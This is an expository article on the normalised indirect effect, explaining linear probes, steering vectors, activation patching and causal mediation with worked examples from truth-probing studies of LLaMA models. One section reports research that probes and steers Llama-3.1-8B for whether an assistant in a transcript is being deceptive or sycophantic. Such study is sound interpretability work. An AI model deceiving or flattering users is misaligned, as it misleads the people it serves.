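# The normalised indirect effect: testing whether a direction in a language model's activations drives its answers

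## Hidden states, directions and causal mediation

The normalised indirect effect (NIE) measures how strongly a direction in a language model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes a text) influences the model's answers. Researchers use it to check findings from probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property of a text, such as whether a statement is true, from the activations. A probe can predict the property well even if the model doesn't use that information. To compute the NIE, researchers shift the activations along the probe's direction and record what fraction of the normal difference in the model's answers the shift reproduces. Marks and Tegmark introduced this form of the measure in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) for true and false statements in LLaMA-2, a family of language models from Meta. Papers from 2026 apply it to metaphor, deception, high-stakes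 situations and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

### From a prompt to an answer

One example prompt is "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'. This statement is:". *Fruta* means fruit, so a model that knows Spanish should continue with FALSE. Marks and Tegmark put two solved examples before each statement they tested, which gets the model to answer TRUE or FALSE.

A language model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (5,120 of them in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (40 in that model). In each layer, an attention block brings information to a token position from the positions before it, and a feed-forward network then processes the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector already there, so the vector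 at each position is a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream.

A hidden state, or activation, is the vector at one token position after one layer. The prompt produces a grid of hidden states, one for each position and layer. In the first layers, the hidden state at "goat" contains little more than the identity of that word. In later layers, it can also contain information that attention has brought in, for example that the sentence pairs "goat" with "fruta". The statement is complete at the full stop after "goat", so a hidden state there can contain information about the whole statement, including whether it is true. Marks and Tegmark took the hidden states for their probes from this position.

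The answer comes from the last position in the prompt, the colon. The model multiplies the final hidden state there by a matrix, the unembedding matrix, which gives one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(t) = exp(logit of t) / (sum of exp(logit) over all tokens)

Suppose TRUE has a logit of 1, FALSE has a logit of 3, and every other token has negligible probability. The probabilities of TRUE and FALSE are then about 0.12 and 0.88. An experimenter can summarise the model's answer as a probability difference, P(TRUE) minus P(FALSE), which is about −0.76 here, or as a logit difference, which is −2. The same change in the logit difference can produce very different changes in the probability difference. Raising the logit difference from −2 to 0 raises the probability difference from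 about −0.76 to 0, but raising it from −6 to −4 raises the probability difference only from about −0.995 to −0.964. When one answer already has nearly all the probability, a real change inside the model can therefore have little effect on the probabilities.

Interpretability researchers also apply the unembedding matrix to hidden states from earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens. According to *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026), it shows that intermediate hidden states already resemble predictions of the next token. The logit lens is useful for information that the model is close to expressing as a word. For a property such as the truth of a statement, which the middle layers may represent in some other form, researchers usually train a probe.

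### Probes and directions

A linear probe for truth computes

p(h) = σ(θ · h + b)

where h is a hidden state, θ is a vector of the same length, and b is a constant. The product θ · h multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, and the logistic function σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. To train the probe, the experimenter runs the model on many statements with known labels, saves one hidden state for each, and adjusts θ and b until p(h) is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. The language model itself does not change. The test comes on statements that played no part in the training: Marks and Tegmark held back 20 per cent of each dataset, and also tried their probes on datasets with other topics and other sentence structures.

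The probe uses only how far a hidden state lies along θ, which is why researchers call θ a direction. If true statements tend to lie further along θ than false ones, θ is a candidate for the model's "truth direction". A model represents a concept linearly if some direction in the space of hidden states corresponds to that concept. The linear representation hypothesis is the conjecture that models represent many concepts in this way. Such a direction is usually a weighted mixture of many neurons, so researchers can't find it by examining neurons one at a time.

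The probe is kept linear, even though a larger classifier might score higher, because a linear probe is much less able to work out the answer itself. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes between information being present in a hidden state and being linearly extractable from it, and adds that the decoder's complexity also matters. For example, anyone who knows Spanish can tell from the words "fruta" and "goat" whether the statement is true. A large enough classifier could learn the translations and label the statement correctly from a hidden state that contained only those two words.

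### Readable information and used information

Even a perfect linear probe shows only a correlation. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, both +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the later layers multiply the first number by zero. A probe on the first number would classify every statement correctly, but changing that number would not change the model's answer, which depends only on the second.

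In real networks, a hidden state can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later computation accesses, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) measured the gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses, for one True/False probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The study broke down the probe's direction with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses a hidden state as a combination of many learned features, few of them active at a time. It then ranked the features by how closely they align with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's behaviour is to them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12 per cent. Deleting features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27 per cent of the model's outputs. Deleting the same number of features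 that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6 per cent, and deleting random ones flipped 1 per cent. The probe-only features did alter the probe's own output, as one would expect if the information is readable but mostly unused. The percentages come from one probe on one model and may not carry over to others, but they do show that a feature's alignment with a probe is a poor guide to whether the model relies on it.

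A hidden state with a poor probe score can still influence a model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied object counting in vision transformers, which share the general design of language models but process image patches instead of words. In the middle layers, the patches containing objects influenced the answer, although probes recovered the count from them only weakly. In the final layers, probes recovered the count accurately from the same patches, but those hidden states had no causal influence on the answer. The paper's suggested explanation is that attention carries the information to the position that produces the answer around the middle of the network, after which the copies left behind no longer matter. Counting objects is far from judging truth in language, but a language model also has to move information to its answer position by attention, so the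 choice of layer and position could matter just as much there.

A probe may also respond to something that merely accompanies the concept. Marks and Tegmark tested for this with a dataset they called "likely", which consists of text that makes no factual claims and ends with either the token the model considered most probable or its hundredth choice. Probes trained on this dataset learn to separate probable text from improbable text without seeing any truth labels. They were still accurate on the Spanish translation statements, because the truth of those statements has a correlation of 0.95 with their probability under LLaMA-2-70B. When the statements are negated ("does not mean"), the correlation is −0.89, and the same probes did worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability are negatively correlated like this. Somebody who had tested only on the plain translation statements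 could easily have mistaken a probability direction for a truth direction.

A probe can also score well by memorising which words tend to go with which label. Researchers check for this with control tasks, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes. They assign random labels to word types and measure how well a probe learns them. If the probe does about as well on the random labels as on the real ones, its accuracy is weak evidence about the concept.

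Better datasets and control tasks make it more plausible that a probe has found the right concept, but they don't show whether the model uses the probe's direction. Testing that requires changing the hidden state and seeing how the answer changes, if at all.

### Causal mediation

Statisticians have a framework for such questions, which they developed for studying people. A treatment changes an outcome, and the researcher wants to know how much of the change passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. The usual definitions for cases where the direct and indirect effects may not sum to the total effect come from *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), first published in 2001. In one of its examples, a drug causes headaches, and patients treat them with aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. The drug is the treatment, aspirin is the mediator, and recovery is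 the outcome.

Write 1 for giving the drug and 0 for withholding it. M(1) is the amount of aspirin a patient would take on the drug, and M(0) the amount the same patient would take without it. Y(x, m) is the patient's outcome with treatment x and aspirin intake m, and E stands for the average over all patients. The total effect compares the two ordinary situations:

total effect = E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

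The natural indirect effect keeps the drug away from everyone and changes only the aspirin:

natural indirect effect = E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

The unusual term is Y(0, M(1)). It describes a patient who does not get the drug but takes as much aspirin as he or she would have taken on it. Any change in recovery must then come from the aspirin. (Statisticians shorten "natural indirect effect" to NIE as well, which invites confusion with the normalised indirect effect.)

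Suppose that 20 of every 100 patients take aspirin without the drug, and 80 of every 100 take it with the drug. Without the drug, 30 per cent of patients recover if they take no aspirin and 50 per cent recover if they do. With the drug, these rates are 50 and 80 per cent. Assume also that patients who take aspirin are otherwise the same as those who do not.

| Drug | Patients taking aspirin | In symbols | Recoveries per 100 |
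|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | 20 | Y(0, M(0)) | 34 |
| Given | 80 | Y(1, M(1)) | 74 |
| Withheld | 80 | Y(0, M(1)) | 46 |
| Given | 20 | Y(1, M(0)) | 56 |

The first row, for instance, is 80 × 0.3 + 20 × 0.5 = 34. The total effect is 74 − 34 = 40 extra recoveries, and the natural indirect effect is 46 − 34 = 12. Changing the aspirin alone therefore reproduces 12/40, or 30 per cent, of the drug's total effect.

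Part of the other 70 per cent also depends on aspirin. Giving the drug while holding aspirin at its old level produces 56 − 34 = 22 extra recoveries, which is the natural direct effect. Adding the indirect effect of 12 gives 34, which is 6 short of the total of 40. The missing 6 arise because aspirin helps more when the drug is also given. Chen and Lin (2025), in *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect*, define the indirect effect with the drug given throughout, as Y(1, M(1)) minus Y(1, M(0)). That version is 18, or 45 per cent of the total, and adding the direct effect gives 40. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) mentions both versions and notes that the one with the treatment held at 0 does not add up with the direct effect to the total.

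In extreme cases, a mediator can have an indirect effect of zero and still matter a great deal in combination with something else. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only together with aspirin. The drug has no natural direct effect on this patient. If aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, the natural indirect effect, with the drug withheld, is also zero, even though the drug cures the patient and could not do so without the aspirin.

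### The mediator inside a language model

Y(0, M(1)) is very hard to measure outside a computer, because nobody can give a patient the drug, see how much aspirin they then take, and go back and withhold the drug from the same patient as they were before. Chen and Lin say that real-world experiments cannot observe such quantities, so statisticians have to estimate them using assumptions, some of which no experiment can check.

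An experimenter can rerun a language model on the same prompt with the same weights and get the same logits. The experimenter can also overwrite any hidden state partway through a run and let the remaining layers compute the rest. Rocchetti and Ferrara, in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Large Language Models*, describe the results as "genuine counterfactual outputs". The assumptions about patients are therefore not needed here, at least for the prompts that the experimenter runs.

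The remaining step is to choose the mediator. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) treat a network's computation as a causal graph from input to output. Any part in between can serve as a mediator, such as a single neuron, the output of a whole layer, or a direction. The network's architecture already defines its neurons and layers, but finding a direction that mixes many neurons takes an outside tool such as a probe. The probe only supplies a candidate direction, which the mediation experiment then tests.

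In the Spanish example, the treatment is whether the statement is true, with 0 for false ("goat") and 1 for true ("fruit"). The outcome is P(TRUE) minus P(FALSE) after the colon. The total effect is the difference in that outcome between true and false statements, averaged over many pairs of words. The mediator is the position of certain hidden states along the proposed truth direction. The experimenter approximates Y(0, M(1)) by leaving "goat" in the prompt and moving those hidden states along the direction by about the average difference between true and false statements. This is looser than the textbook definition because every statement gets the same shift instead of its own value of M(1).

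The word "goat" is still in the prompt, and later layers can still attend to it. If they compute the answer from that word, the shift will change little. If the answer depends on the position along the direction, the model should start to treat the false statement as true. The normalised indirect effect measures how much of the total effect appears when only the mediator moves along the direction.

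## Adding a direction to a model's activations

To move a hidden state h along a direction, an experimenter adds a vector θ to it partway through a run:

h → h + θ

The remaining layers then compute the answer from the shifted state. Researchers call this steering. The experimenter must choose which hidden states to shift, which direction to shift them in, and how long to make θ. Each choice can change the NIE considerably, so two scores are comparable only if these choices were similar.

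### Where to push

In LLaMA-2-13B, a prompt of 50 tokens produces 2,000 hidden states. To find the ones that influence the answer, Marks and Tegmark used a technique called activation patching. They took two prompts that differ in one word. One ends with the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada". The other has "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true. They ran the model on the Toronto prompt and saved its hidden states. Then they ran it on the Chicago prompt, replaced a single hidden state with its counterpart from the Toronto run, and let the later layers compute the answer. They repeated this for each position and layer, and recorded how far each replacement moved the answer from FALSE toward TRUE.

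Replacements had a clear effect at the city name, at the end of the statement (its last word and the full stop), and at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

The hidden states at the city name are unsuitable for steering toward truth. "Canada" comes after "Chicago", and attention only brings in information from earlier positions, so a hidden state at "Chicago" can't depend on whether the statement is true. Replacing it with the hidden state for "Toronto" changes the answer because the model then processes a different statement. A direction found there could separate cities, but not true statements from false ones.

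By the end of the prompt, the model has already computed its answer. When Marks and Tegmark applied the unembedding matrix directly to the hidden states at this position, the highest-scoring tokens were "true", "True" and "TRUE". Adding a direction there could therefore produce the answer TRUE just by raising that word's score, regardless of what the model had computed about Chicago.

The remaining hidden states are those at the end of the statement, where the model has processed every word but later layers still have to turn the information into an answer. Marks and Tegmark hypothesised that these hidden states represent the statement's truth, and chose them for steering. The patching result alone doesn't establish this, because each replacement also copied everything else that differs between the Toronto and Chicago runs, including the identity of the city. Steering is a narrower test because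 it changes the hidden states along only a single direction.

The right place to add the direction also depends on the model and the statements. Marks and Tegmark found that in the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, information about the whole statement collects over the closing punctuation. In the 70-billion-parameter version, they found this for statements about cities but not for Spanish translations. An experimenter who assumed the same location for both kinds of statement could steer hidden states that hardly affect the answer, and wrongly conclude that the model has no truth direction.

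In longer texts, it is less obvious where to add the direction. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer model, transcripts of dialogues and asked it questions such as whether the assistant in the dialogue was being deceptive. They added the direction at every token of the transcript, but not to the worked examples or the question. To choose the layers, they steered one layer at a time, then took the five consecutive layers with the largest combined effect. These were layers 11 to 15 for deception and 6 to 10 for both high-stakes situations and sycophancy.

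The probes worked best at layer 12 for deception, layer 20 for high-stakes situations and layer 19 for sycophancy. For high-stakes situations, the best layer for detection was ten layers after the last steered one, so steering only at the layer with the highest probe accuracy could miss most of the effect. One possible reason is that the model has already moved the information to the answer position by layer 20, and changing it in the transcript then has little further effect.

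### Which direction

Marks and Tegmark compared three ways to find a direction, and the simplest uses only averages. Let μ+ be the mean hidden state of the true statements and μ− the mean hidden state of the false ones, both taken at the same layer and token position. The mean-difference direction is

Δμ = μ+ − μ−

Marks and Tegmark call it the "mass-mean" direction. Its length, the distance between the two means, is the activation gap.

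The logistic-regression direction is the weight vector w of a trained probe, p(h) = σ(w · h + b), where the weights are now called w to distinguish them from the push θ. This direction is perpendicular to the boundary between the hidden states the probe classifies as true and those it classifies as false. It can differ from Δμ because training may tilt the boundary to reduce interference from another property that varies among the statements. In the steering tests, the mean-difference direction generally had the larger effect.

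Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2023), finds a direction without truth labels. It uses pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and "The city of Chicago is not in Canada". If the probe's outputs for the two statements are p₁ and p₂, training tries to minimise

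(p₁ − (1 − p₂))² + min(p₁, p₂)²

averaged over all pairs. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 for everything, so the second term penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to 0. The experimenter also subtracts the average hidden state of the plain statements from each plain statement, and does the same for the negated ones. Otherwise the probe could satisfy both terms by detecting the word "not".

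The statements used to find a direction also affect what it represents. Suppose a model represents truth along a vector t and has another feature, f, for how closely a statement's words are associated. "The city of Toronto is in Canada" is true and its words are closely associated, so for plain statements about cities the mean difference might be t + f. "The city of Toronto is not in Canada" contains the same closely associated words but is false, so for negated statements the mean difference would be t − f. Averaging the two differences leaves only t.

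Marks and Tegmark proposed this explanation after finding that the directions for plain and negated city statements in LLaMA-13B, an earlier model, were roughly at right angles, as they would be if t and f were perpendicular and equally long. They therefore also computed directions from both kinds of statement together. For the steering test, they used Spanish translation statements, which they had not used to find these directions. A feature that only concerns cities and countries would be unlikely to change the model's answers about translations.

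There is also a mathematical reason to consider the mean difference. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, consider pairs of hidden states, h+ and h−, for examples with and without the desired property. They ask which fixed vector v, added to every h−, makes the average squared distance to its partner h+ as small as possible:

E‖h+ − h− − v‖²

Adding the mean of h+ − h− to every h− minimises the average squared distance to the corresponding h+, for the same reason that the mean of a list of numbers minimises the average squared distance to them. But the model's answer may depend on only a small part of a hidden state, and the vector that brings the whole state closest to its target may not have the largest effect on that part.

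### How far to push

The length of w depends on how the experimenter trained the probe, for example on how strongly the training penalised large weights. Adding w itself would therefore give a push of arbitrary size. Marks and Tegmark instead scale each direction so that

p(μ− + θ) = p(μ+)

After the push, the average false statement gets the same output from the probe as the average true statement. The logistic function σ always increases, so its outputs are equal only if its inputs are equal:

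w · (μ− + θ) + b = w · μ+ + b

Subtracting w · μ− + b from both sides gives

w · θ = w · Δμ

Many vectors satisfy this equation. But the push has to lie along the probe's direction, so θ = cw for some number c. Substituting this gives c|w|² = w · Δμ, and therefore

θ = w (w · Δμ) / |w|²

Doubling the probe's weights or reversing their sign leaves θ unchanged. The sign invariance is useful for CCS, which finds an axis without determining which end corresponds to true statements. Calibrating with Δμ makes θ point towards the true end, but computing Δμ requires labelled statements. For the mean-difference direction, w = Δμ, so the formula simplifies to θ = Δμ.

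Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and the average hidden state is (−2, −1) for false statements and (2, 1) for true ones. Then Δμ = (4, 2), and the activation gap is √20, or about 4.47. Suppose also that logistic regression gives w = (0.6, −0.2) and b = 0. A probe can have a negative weight on the second number, even though true statements have the higher average there, if the two numbers tend to rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to truth.

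Here w · Δμ = 0.6 × 4 − 0.2 × 2 = 2, and |w|² = 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.4. The calibrated push is (2/0.4)w = 5w = (3, −1).

| Hidden state | Position | w · h | Probe output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average false statement | (−2, −1) | −1 | 0.27 |
| Average true statement | (2, 1) | 1 | 0.73 |
| Average false statement plus Δμ | (2, 1) | 1 | 0.73 |
| Average false statement plus the logistic-regression push | (1, −2) | 1 | 0.73 |

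Both pushes produce the same probe output, but only the mean-difference push reaches the average true statement. The logistic-regression push is about 3.16 long, compared with 4.47 for the activation gap, and ends about 3.16 away from the average true statement.

The calibrated push is the projection of Δμ onto w, so its length is the activation gap multiplied by the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between Δμ and w. At 45 degrees, as in the example, it is about 71 per cent of the gap, and at 80 degrees it is 17 per cent. Bajwa and Poesio adopted this calibration and describe a coefficient of +1 as moving the average example without the behaviour onto the average example with it. This is true for the mean difference, but pushing along any other direction makes the two averages match only in their position along that direction and leaves the rest of the difference between them.

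Marks and Tegmark subtract the same θ to make the model treat true statements as false. Bajwa and Poesio also multiply θ by coefficients from −2 to +2.

### Steering several layers at once

The calibration sets the size of a single addition, but Marks and Tegmark add θ at several layers. In the first version of their paper, the chosen hidden states for LLaMA-2-13B are in layers 8 to 14, so they add θ seven times at each steered position. A later version takes the hidden states for the probes from layer 15. Both versions add the same vector to every hidden state in the chosen group.

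These pushes accumulate because each layer adds its output to the vector already in the residual stream. Write f(h) for what the next layer adds to a hidden state h. Without steering, the next hidden state is h + f(h). If the experimenter adds θ before that layer and again after it, the result is

h + θ + f(h + θ) + θ = [h + f(h)] + 2θ + [f(h + θ) − f(h)]

The first bracket is the ordinary hidden state, 2θ is the sum of the two pushes, and the last bracket is the change in the layer's output caused by the first push. If that change is small, the hidden state shifts by about 2θ, and steering at seven layers shifts it by about 7θ. The total shift is smaller if the change in output partly cancels the first push, and larger if it is in the same direction.

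With the mean-difference direction, a total displacement of 7θ would be seven activation gaps, so calibrating each push to one gap does not guarantee that the later layers receive activations like those of an ordinary true statement. A large displacement can also affect unrelated information, because LLaMA models rescale the hidden state to a standard size before each attention or feed-forward block. If the component along θ is much larger, everything else in the rescaled state is smaller.

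Using one vector at every layer also assumes that the direction doesn't change between layers, which may not be true. Marks and Tegmark plotted hidden states from LLaMA-2-13B for statements about cities and for negated versions of those statements. In early layers, the direction separating true from false statements in one set was opposite to that in the other. The two directions then became roughly perpendicular, and finally aligned. A vector computed at layer 15 may therefore approximate the truth direction less well at layer 8. The activation gap can also change with depth, so an added vector equal in size to the gap at layer 15 may be several times the gap at layer 8.

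Bajwa and Poesio avoid this mismatch by recomputing and recalibrating the direction at each of their five layers. This makes each push the right size for its layer, but the pushes still add up across layers, so their total can exceed the activation gap at the last layer. Suppose the mean-difference direction is the same at three consecutive layers, but the gap grows from 4 to 5 to 6. Ignoring changes in the layers' own outputs, the recalibrated pushes total 4 + 5 + 6 = 15, or 2.5 times the gap at the last layer. Using the last layer's vector at all three layers would give 18, or three times that gap.

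Steering a single layer would avoid the accumulation. But if attention carries information from the statement to the answer position at several layers, a push at the last of them cannot affect what the earlier ones have already carried over. A push at the first may fade if later layers write the original information back into the hidden state. Bajwa and Poesio chose a block of layers because they found that the causal effect was spread across neighbouring layers. Another option is to divide θ by the number of steered layers. If the same vector is used throughout, the pushes would then add up to one gap, though the layers' own outputs could still change the total.

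### Earlier and related methods

The shift along the difference of means comes from *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), by Li, Patel and colleagues, who wanted to make LLaMA models answer questions more truthfully. They steered attention heads, the parallel units of an attention block, each of which produces its own short vector. They first trained a logistic-regression probe on each head's output. The best probes predicted whether an answer was truthful with up to 83.3 per cent accuracy, according to Bau Lab, an interpretability research group. Li and colleagues then shifted the outputs of the heads with the most accurate probes while the model wrote its answers. They tried logistic-regression, mean-difference and CCS directions, the same three kinds that Marks and Tegmark later compared.

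They calibrated the push differently. IBM's *Inference-Time Intervention (ITI)*, the documentation for a software implementation, gives the size of the push as

α × σ × θ̂

where θ̂ is the direction scaled to length 1, σ is here the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, and α is a multiplier, set to 15 for LLaMA-7B. The standard deviation measures how much the activations vary, which is different from how far apart the truthful and untruthful averages are. If the averages for some head were 1.5 standard deviations apart, for example, a push of 15 standard deviations would be ten times the difference between them. Such a large push may be reasonable when the aim is to improve a model's answers, and the method did raise scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. For a test of whether the model normally uses a direction, it is harder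 to interpret, since ordinary inputs may never move the activations that far.

Im and Li identify a related problem with adding a classifier's weights to a model's activations. In the ideal case, where every positive hidden state equals its negative partner plus the same vector, a classifier may find roughly the right direction but the wrong length. Scaling by the standard deviation does not guarantee the right length, but Marks and Tegmark's calibration does if the direction is correct.

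Contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery and colleagues describe in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2024), also uses a mean difference, but adds it to the residual stream at a single layer. They ran the model on hundreds of pairs of multiple-choice prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows the desired behaviour and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. Subtracting one prompt's hidden state from the other's removes much of what the prompts share, and averaging these differences over all pairs gives the steering vector. This average equals the difference of the two means, so the formula is the same as Marks and Tegmark's. Panickssery and colleagues chose the layer by steering at each one in turn and taking the one with the largest effect. They also varied the multiplier and found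 that large values made the model's open-ended writing worse.

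## How the normalised indirect effect is defined and read

After choosing a direction, a set of hidden states and the size of the push, the experimenter needs a way to score the result. Marks and Tegmark used the probability difference (PD), which is P(TRUE) minus P(FALSE) at the end of the prompt. They put each Spanish translation statement in turn at the end of the same prompt and took three averages:

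- PD+ is the average for true statements without steering.
- PD− is the average for false statements without steering.
- PD−* is the average for the false statements with θ added to the chosen hidden states.

The normalised indirect effect (NIE) of steering from false to true is

NIE (false → true) = (PD−* − PD−) / (PD+ − PD−)

The normalised indirect effect is the change that steering causes, divided by the output gap. The output gap is the difference between the unsteered model's average answers to true and false statements.

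In the opposite experiment, they subtracted θ while the model processed true statements. If PD+* is the average for true statements steered in this way, then

NIE (true → false) = (PD+* − PD+) / (PD− − PD+)

Here the numerator and denominator are normally both negative, so a positive score again means the answers moved in the intended direction. If both experiments use the same statements, their denominators differ only in sign, although Bajwa and Poesio describe them as separate. Any difference in the size of the two scores then comes from the numerators.

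In an invented example, a model has PD− = −0.60 and PD+ = 0.50, so the output gap is 1.10. Adding θ raises the average for false statements to PD−* = 0.27, a change of 0.87, so the NIE is 0.87/1.10 = 0.79. Subtracting θ lowers the average for true statements from 0.50 to −0.16, so the NIE in that direction is −0.66/−1.10 = 0.60.

Researchers can apply the formula to another concept by changing only the question and the two answer words. Bajwa and Poesio used YES and NO, with PD− as the average for transcripts that lack the behaviour. In *The Geometry of Metaphor*, Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026) asked models whether sentences such as "The welcome is warm" were metaphoric or literal. Llama-3.1-8B splits "metaphor" into two tokens, so they used the probability of the first, "metaph".

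### What a score means

An NIE of 0 means steering left the average answer unchanged. Individual answers may still have changed if some moved up and others moved down by the same total amount.

An NIE of 1 means that the steered false statements got the same average PD as ordinary true statements. Li and colleagues call this a "complete shift in model predictions", which is too strong. For example, a model might prefer TRUE for every statement, with an average PD of 0.3 for false statements and 0.7 for true ones. Steering that raises the false statements' average to 0.7 would then have an NIE of 1, even though the model already preferred TRUE for them.

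Scores above 1 mean that steering moved the average answer past its target. In the first version of *The Geometry of Truth*, the highest score for steering from true to false was 1.41, in LLaMA-13B. Without steering, the model answered TRUE to true statements with an average probability of 77 per cent. With steering, it answered FALSE to them with an average probability of 92 per cent. If TRUE and FALSE together had all the probability, PD fell from 0.54 to −0.84, a change of −1.38. Dividing 1.38 by 1.41 gives an output gap of about 0.98, so PD− would be about −0.44, which corresponds to a 72 per cent probability of FALSE for unsteered false statements. The model was therefore more confident in answering FALSE to steered true statements than to statements that were actually false. Steering that accumulates over seven layers could easily have this effect.

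A negative score means that the push moved the average answer the wrong way. When Bajwa and Poesio steered toward sycophancy with the mean-difference direction, on held-out examples of the same kind as their training data, the NIE was 0.19 at a coefficient of 0.5, −0.53 at 1 and 0.68 at 2. Depending on the coefficient, an experimenter could have concluded that the direction has a weak effect, the opposite effect or a fairly strong one. (When the coefficient itself is negative, a negative score is the expected result.)

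PD always lies between −1 and 1, which limits the possible scores. For steering from false to true, they are

lowest NIE = (−1 − PD−) / (PD+ − PD−)

highest NIE = (1 − PD−) / (PD+ − PD−)

In the invented example, these are −0.36 and 1.45. The distance between them is always 2 divided by the output gap, so scores can be very large when the model's outputs barely differ between the two classes.

In Bajwa and Poesio's results for high-stakes situations, for example, the mean-difference direction scored between −4.30 and 1.57 on held-out data of the same kind as the training data, depending on the coefficient. This range is 5.87 wide, so the output gap was at most 2/5.87, or 0.34. The scores levelled off at both ends (−4.24 and −4.30 at coefficients of −1 and −2, and 1.54 and 1.57 at +1 and +2), so PD had probably come close to −1 and 1. If so, the unsteered averages were about 0.47 for low-stakes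 transcripts and 0.81 for high-stakes ones, so the model tended to answer YES to both. Steering would then only have to move about 17 percentage points of probability from NO to YES to score 1.

On a second dataset, of real conversations between people and an AI assistant, negative coefficients never took the score for this direction below −0.08. This is probably because the model was already almost certain to answer NO to the low-stakes conversations, so PD had almost no room to fall. The difference between −4.30 and −0.08 doesn't show that the direction has about fifty times as much influence on one kind of text as on the other.

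The NIEs of different directions can also add up to more than 1, so an NIE is not a direction's share of the model's judgement. When LLaMA-13B was steered from false to true, the mean-difference direction from plain and negated city statements scored 0.95, and the direction from the "likely" dataset, which separates probable from improbable text, scored 0.61. This may be because the directions overlap, or because either of two different signals can change the model's answer.

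### Flip rates

The NIE is different from the flip rate, which is the fraction of answers that change. For steering from false to true, the flip rate is the fraction of statements for which the model gave FALSE a higher probability than TRUE before steering and a lower one afterwards. An NIE of 0.8 therefore does not mean that 80 per cent of the answers changed.

The same NIE can correspond to very different flip rates. In the earlier example, steering raises the average PD from −0.60 to 0.27, which gives an NIE of 0.79. Suppose the model initially prefers FALSE for every false statement. If steering moves each of these statements to a PD of exactly 0.27, the model now prefers TRUE for all of them, and the flip rate is 100 per cent. If steering instead moves 27 per cent of them to a PD of 1 and the rest to just below 0, the average is still about 0.27, but the flip rate is only 27 per cent.

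The score can even reach 0.8 without any answer flipping. Suppose PD− is −0.9 and PD+ is 0.1. A push that raises the PD of every false statement from −0.9 to −0.1 covers 0.8 of the gap, but the model still gives FALSE a higher probability than TRUE each time.

Li and colleagues measured both the NIE and the flip rate for Llama-3.1-8B. When they steered metaphoric adjective sentences toward "literal", the NIE was 0.23 and 7 of 21 answers (33 per cent) flipped. For metaphoric noun sentences, such as "The book is a puzzle", the NIE was slightly lower, at about 0.20, but 14 of 27 answers (52 per cent) flipped. The samples are small, so the difference in flip rates could be due to chance. The flip rates also include only sentences that the model classified correctly before steering, whereas the formula for the NIE averages over each class. This may explain some of the disagreement between the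 two measures.

"Flip rate" needs a definition wherever it appears, because Li and colleagues also use it for sentences that the model first classified incorrectly, where a flip is a correction. In a third experiment, the model explains what an adjective means in a sentence, and another language model judges whether steering changed the explanation from literal to metaphorical.

Flip rates are easier to interpret than the NIE, but they depend entirely on whether PD crosses zero. A change from −0.01 to 0.01 counts as a flip, while a change from −0.9 to −0.1 does not. If an experimenter reports both, readers can tell whether a high NIE comes from many changed answers or mainly from changes in confidence.

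### Probabilities and logits

Marks and Tegmark, Bajwa and Poesio, and Li and colleagues all calculate the NIE from probabilities, so the score is not the fraction of a logit gap that steering closes. The two are easy to confuse because the same researchers may use a different scale when they look for the right hidden states. Li and colleagues, for example, measured the results of activation patching by the difference in log probability between "metaph" and "literal". This equals the logit difference, because both log probabilities contain the same normalising term, which cancels.

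To see how the scales are related, let d be the logit of TRUE minus the logit of FALSE, and assume that no other token has any probability. Then

P(TRUE) = e^d / (e^d + 1)

P(FALSE) = 1 / (e^d + 1)

and subtracting the second from the first gives

PD = (e^d − 1) / (e^d + 1) = tanh(d/2)

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that is steep around zero and flattens out as it approaches −1 and 1.

Suppose d is −4 for every false statement and +4 for every true one. The output gap is then 8 in logits and about 1.93 in probabilities. The table gives the scores for pushes of different sizes on both scales.

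| Increase in d | Steered d | Steered PD | NIE from logits | NIE from probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | −0.76 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 8 | 0.999 | 1.50 | 1.02 |

The probability scale makes the small push look weaker and the push of 6 look stronger, and it hides nearly all of the overshoot in the last row. It can also produce unequal scores for the two steering directions if the model is less certain about one class than the other.

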